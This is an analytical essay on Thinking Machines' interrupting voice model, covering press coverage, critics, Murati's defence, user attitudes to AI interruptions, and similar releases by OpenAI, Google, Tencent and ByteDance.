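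Even so, a raised hand lets the model signal for a turn to speak without interrupting the speaker. It works only if the speaker is looking at a screen, and someone absorbed in talking might go more than a minute without looking at it, so it would be useless for urgent warnings.

The most natural way to keep a machine from interrupting is to say "let me finish", but this works only if the machine understands the request. One person told the robotic coach that they were thinking, and the robot took this as their answer and moved on to the next question. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, a student told the assistant that they would write a line of code themselves. It replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line.

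A full-duplex model can hear "let me finish" while it is talking. The commercial models in the *DuplexAct* tests stopped every time a user interrupted. Staying quiet through the pauses that follow is harder, and models have a poor record of remembering that a user has cancelled a request. Developers could add a button that silences the model until the user releases it. A person who stutters could then take as long as they needed without being interrupted, but the button should not block a warning about a fire.

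## How the press received an AI designed to interrupt

Semafor published three short paragraphs about interaction models on 13 May 2026, two days after the announcement. It opens with a joke, offering the product to anyone who has thought "I wish my AI interrupted me more". It then fairly summarizes Mira Murati's pitch that other voice models tend to wait for the user to finish, while hers would join in as a person might. In the last paragraph, Semafor writes that Thinking Machines has $2 billion in venture funding and needs a product different enough to attract users from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that voice is a priority for the whole industry and the top labs can release something similar.

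The joke implies that hardly anyone wants to be interrupted by an AI. The business argument depends on larger companies copying the product, which they would have little reason to do if nobody wanted it. Semafor gives no evidence for the joke, which is only a one-line opener, but it does give a reason for the business doubt. Readers can now check that doubt against almost seven months of releases by other companies.

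### What other outlets put first

The technology news site Dataconomy put interruption in its headline, *Thinking Machines unveils AI that can interrupt users in real-time*. Çıtak (2026) says in the first sentence that the company intends the technology to let AI interrupt people. This presents one of the model's abilities as its purpose, but the company had described that purpose as helping people stay involved in their work. Çıtak is more careful in the last paragraph, writing that nobody can confirm how well the model works in practice until people can use it.

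Financial Express calls the model "preemptive" and says it has drawn attention for its ability to cut in and correct the user. It presents this ability only as a benefit, promising that users will "stay in flow". It also gives "jump in when you pause" as an example of natural interruption, though users of older assistants complain about being interrupted this way because they often pause to think.

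Two other outlets wrote mainly about delays and business uses. VentureBeat asked whether AI was leaving the era of turn-based chat and foresaw a "huge boon to enterprises". SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* (2026) suggests that AI must respond without lag before it can assist in work such as surgery. Both imagine a model that watches a laboratory or factory and speaks up as soon as somebody breaks a safety rule. Such a warning might well interrupt someone, but both articles present it as an alert rather than an interruption.

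VentureBeat was more hopeful about the model than the company's results justify. It suggests, based on two video tests, that the model could serve as a "real-time auditor for high-stakes physical tasks". The model failed on almost two-thirds of the videos in one of those tests, and in the other it scored little better than it would have by staying silent. VentureBeat also says that the model nearly doubled its main competitors' scores on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, but its score is 66% higher than GPT-Realtime-2's 46.8 and 43% higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's.

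The Decoder presented the launch as a dispute with OpenAI about how to design voice AI. It also reported that Thinking Machines' model scored lower than GPT-Realtime-2 on Audio MultiChallenge, a test of intelligence and instruction following. The model scored 43.4%, compared with 48.5% for GPT-Realtime-2 when given the most time to reason. The Decoder described Thinking Machines as a company under pressure that had reached a $12 billion valuation without a product, had reportedly sought more money at a valuation of about $50 billion without completing the deal by the end of 2025, and had since lost several key employees.

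None of these writers describes using the model. Three of the outlets said it was not yet available to the public, and Financial Express cites the company's video as its evidence that the model can correct people. Journalists could therefore report what the company said and compare the model with earlier systems, but they could not say how it feels to be interrupted by it. Lily Zhang repeated some of the demonstrations, but with an assistant she had built herself.

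### An old ability in a larger model

The blogger Sean Goedecke also worked from the company's post and video, but asked which parts were new. He argues that any full-duplex model can interrupt, including the earlier Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat. In his view, the company highlighted these behaviours because they impress people who don't know the earlier models. He calls it "at least a little shady" that the video so heavily emphasises simultaneous translation, which he considers a general feature of full-duplex audio.

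The model's size and its use of video did impress him. He estimates that it has about 40 times as many parameters as Moshi in total, and perhaps twice as many active at each step.

Goedecke is right that models could already interrupt, but being able to speak during the user's turn doesn't make a model's interruptions useful. In the *DuplexAct* tests, Moshi interrupted more than any other model but never gave the help or warning needed. Correcting a wrong date requires knowledge and close attention to meaning, and larger models generally have more of both. TML-Interaction-Small's size, which Goedecke admires, may therefore make its interruptions more useful, although no outside test has yet shown that it interrupts any better than Moshi.

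He goes too far when he says other full-duplex models "aren't doing video because they can't". OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, had already released MiniCPM-o 4.5, which watches and listens continuously while it speaks. It has 9 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as TML-Interaction-Small, so his point about scale still holds.

Goedecke also suspects that the company added its background model partly to improve its test results. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the background model raises the score from 76% to 96%, within 0.1 points of GPT-Realtime-2. He grants that any model fast enough for live conversation needs some way to hand off hard problems. The lower score is a better guide for users who want corrections mid-sentence, while the higher one applies to those who ask a hard question and are willing to wait.

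### Murati's defence

Murati said in an interview on 4 June at Bloomberg Tech, a conference in San Francisco, that today's models are almost "deaf and blind" while they think, whereas people convey a lot to each other "when we are silent, when we're thinking, when we are interrupting one another". The interview was published as *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026). Ghaffary (2026) quoted the same remark in July in a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried.

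Research on conversation supports what Murati says about silence and interruption, but this is an argument for a model that notices what the user does. Such a model could register every pause and stop whenever the user interrupted without ever interrupting the user. To justify a model that interrupts, Murati would also have to show that users benefit from hearing some things before they finish speaking.

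She comes closest to this when she says that simultaneous speech creates a "high bandwidth" exchange that helps people stay involved as AI advances. A faster exchange lets a correction arrive sooner, but users do not always want that. Her argument therefore defends full-duplex models in general better than it defends their interruptions.

Her interviewer, Emily Chang, also raised the question behind Semafor's business doubt, asking what bet Thinking Machines was making that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not. Murati replied that one way of advancing AI relies on autonomy and avoids the messiness of human experience, and that too little work had gone into bringing machine intelligence closer to what people know and intend. She compared AI to modern numerals, which let a child do multiplication that would be miserable in Roman numerals.

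She added that the barrier to entry was "incredibly high" but there was plenty of room for something different. A high barrier keeps out newcomers but not OpenAI or Google, which are already past it and were the sort of competitor Semafor had in mind. The rest of her answer describes a difference in priorities, and a larger company can change its priorities.

### Would people refuse an AI that interrupts?

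Semafor's joke hints at an argument that the item never spells out:

- People dislike being interrupted.
- This model interrupts people.
- People do not want products that do things they dislike.
- Therefore, people will not want this model.

People complain about assistants that interrupt. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum about an older version of ChatGPT's voice, says that interrupting makes the assistant seem "rude and annoying" and lacking in social awareness. The writer complains that the assistant cannot tell whether a user has finished speaking or only paused to think, and asks OpenAI to bring back a control that let users hold a finger on the screen until they wanted a reply. The writer does not discuss corrections or warnings.

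Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, tried GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, for a few weeks before its release. It interrupted him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes, which he found "rude and condescending". After looking through his transcripts, he thought one of these laughs came when he was asking where owls hide before dusk.

Both complaints concern interruptions that did not help the user, so they are little evidence of how people feel about corrections they have requested. In the programming experiments, most students preferred an assistant that made unrequested suggestions at a moderate pace to one that only answered questions. It is safer to conclude that people dislike pointless or badly timed interruptions than that they dislike all interruptions.

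Nobody outside the company has measured how often TML-Interaction-Small interrupts people in ordinary use. In the best-documented case of the model correcting someone, the user had asked it to interrupt. The language-teaching company Speak found that a full-duplex model can interrupt its learners less than an older assistant does.

OpenAI marketed much the same ability as a way to stop the model from interrupting users. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports the company's promise that users could interrupt naturally and pause without the model cutting them off. In its own announcement, OpenAI says ChatGPT now waits "instead of jumping in", but also lists interrupting among the choices the model makes many times a second. Semafor's joke would have made little sense about a product described this way, even though both companies' models share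 the design that makes interruption possible.

The word "interruptions" can also mislead readers of headlines. TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* praises Google's assistant for finally handling interruptions, meaning users cutting in on it.

The claim that people reject products with habits they dislike is the weakest part of the argument. Drivers put up with a navigation system that talks over their passengers because they want to know where to turn. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*, the reviewer expected to complain about the voice's artificial "umms" but ended up calling it "annoying but effective". The reviewer could not stand the mannerisms of the Maple voice but found the calmer Arbor easier to tolerate, though its odd pauses were also a problem.

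Willison had mostly stopped using the older voice mode because its model was weak and out of date, but he talked to the new one for an hour while walking his dog. His complaint about the new model's laughing led OpenAI to make it less frequent. He does not say whether the walk came before or after that change, so it doesn't prove that he was willing to put up with the laughing. OpenAI also reports that, in its own evaluations, people who compared the two systems in conversations of five to ten minutes strongly preferred GPT-Live, including for how it handled interruptions. However, the older system had set a low standard.

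A more careful objection would be that people dislike interruptions that are badly timed or that they can't stop, and that models still make too many of these. The independent tests support that objection. But people might still want a model that listens while it speaks, even if they turn the interruptions off or use them only for language practice or rehearsing a talk.

### Whether the larger labs followed

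OpenAI put GPT-Live into ChatGPT on 8 July, 58 days after Thinking Machines announced its model. Semafor was right that a top lab could offer something similar, but OpenAI had begun work before that announcement. On 1 January, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI plans to launch new audio model in the first quarter* (2026) reported, citing the technology news site The Information, that OpenAI was preparing an audio model with a new architecture. eWeek's *Rumor* adds that OpenAI expected the model to be able to speak at the same time as its user.

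The Information did not name the model, but GPT-Live fits the description, though it arrived more than three months late. Uberti and Malkani (2026) also say in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI built the system around the model in six months. They wrote this on 3 August, so the work probably started by early February. OpenAI cannot have got the idea from the May announcement, though it may have hurried because of it.

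Uberti and Malkani also give some evidence that GPT-Live speaks while its users are speaking. OpenAI's server has to turn overlapping talk into a written conversation with separate messages. They explain that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become its own message, but a substantive interjection often should. They do not say how often the model interjects substantively or whether doing so helps.

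Like Thinking Machines' system, GPT-Live also passes difficult questions to a stronger model while it keeps talking. DeepLearning.AI headlined its report on the launch *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Goedecke had predicted in May that rivals could add this division of work fairly easily. OpenAI also already had an audience, since more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. Thinking Machines had the harder job of persuading people to try something new, and it had no public product to offer them.

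Google's progress was more gradual. In September, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented two models built for natural conversation. According to Business Today's *Google announces Gemini 4 Live*, Gemini 3.8 Live took 1.44 seconds to start responding, and its December successor, Gemini 4 Live, takes 0.39. Thinking Machines reported 0.40 seconds in May. These figures do not show that the models are equally quick, because Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* gives the time to the first audio, while Thinking Machines measured the gap between turns in a benchmark.

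Gemini 4 Live most resembles Thinking Machines' demonstrations in its use of the camera. A developer could try to use the feature that Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026) calls proactive video to build something like the demonstration in which the model notices a woman slouching. Having this feature doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Live can correct a user mid-sentence. Google's smart glasses, due on sale on 10 December, will also run the model, at first to answer questions about what is in their camera's view.

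Chinese developers came closest to copying the design as a whole. In *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent*, Ji, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe Gander, a model from the technology company Tencent and several universities. They trained MiniCPM-o 4.5 to choose between listening and speaking in each short chunk of sound and video. This part, which they call the Cerebellum, handles the conversation and passes longer tasks to a "Brain". The Brain can be an existing agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and needs no extra training.

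Ji and colleagues say that splitting the work this way follows earlier designs. The designs they cite include a 2026 work by an author listed only as "Lab", which is almost certainly the Thinking Machines announcement. Gander therefore follows Thinking Machines more clearly than GPT-Live does. Ji and colleagues released Gander's weights, code and data in September, so outside researchers can test it, which they cannot yet do with TML-Interaction-Small.

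Gander interrupts less than its list of abilities suggests. When Ji and colleagues introduce it, the interruptions they describe are by users, not the model. Gander's own unprompted remarks are mostly progress reports and follow-up questions during a task. These are useful, but very different from responding to a request to "interrupt when I say something wrong".

Ji and colleagues also review SeedRealtime, a full-duplex model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It takes in sound, video and text together, and can respond to a change in the scene without being asked. So by September, Thinking Machines was not the only company combining full-duplex speech, video and unprompted remarks. Its model might still choose better moments to speak than these rivals do.

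Semafor doubted whether Thinking Machines could win over users, and that question is still open. Rivals released similar models, but Thinking Machines had not announced a product that customers could choose, so those releases do not show that it lost customers. Semafor also named Anthropic as a company whose users Murati would have to win over. Ji and colleagues mention Anthropic's voice mode as a way of talking to a general assistant, but do not include it in their review of full-duplex models.

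The later launches also partly support the joke. OpenAI advertised an assistant that lets people finish speaking, and Google advertised one that answers faster and comments on what it sees. Both companies evidently believed people wanted more natural conversation, but neither made correcting users mid-sentence its main selling point.
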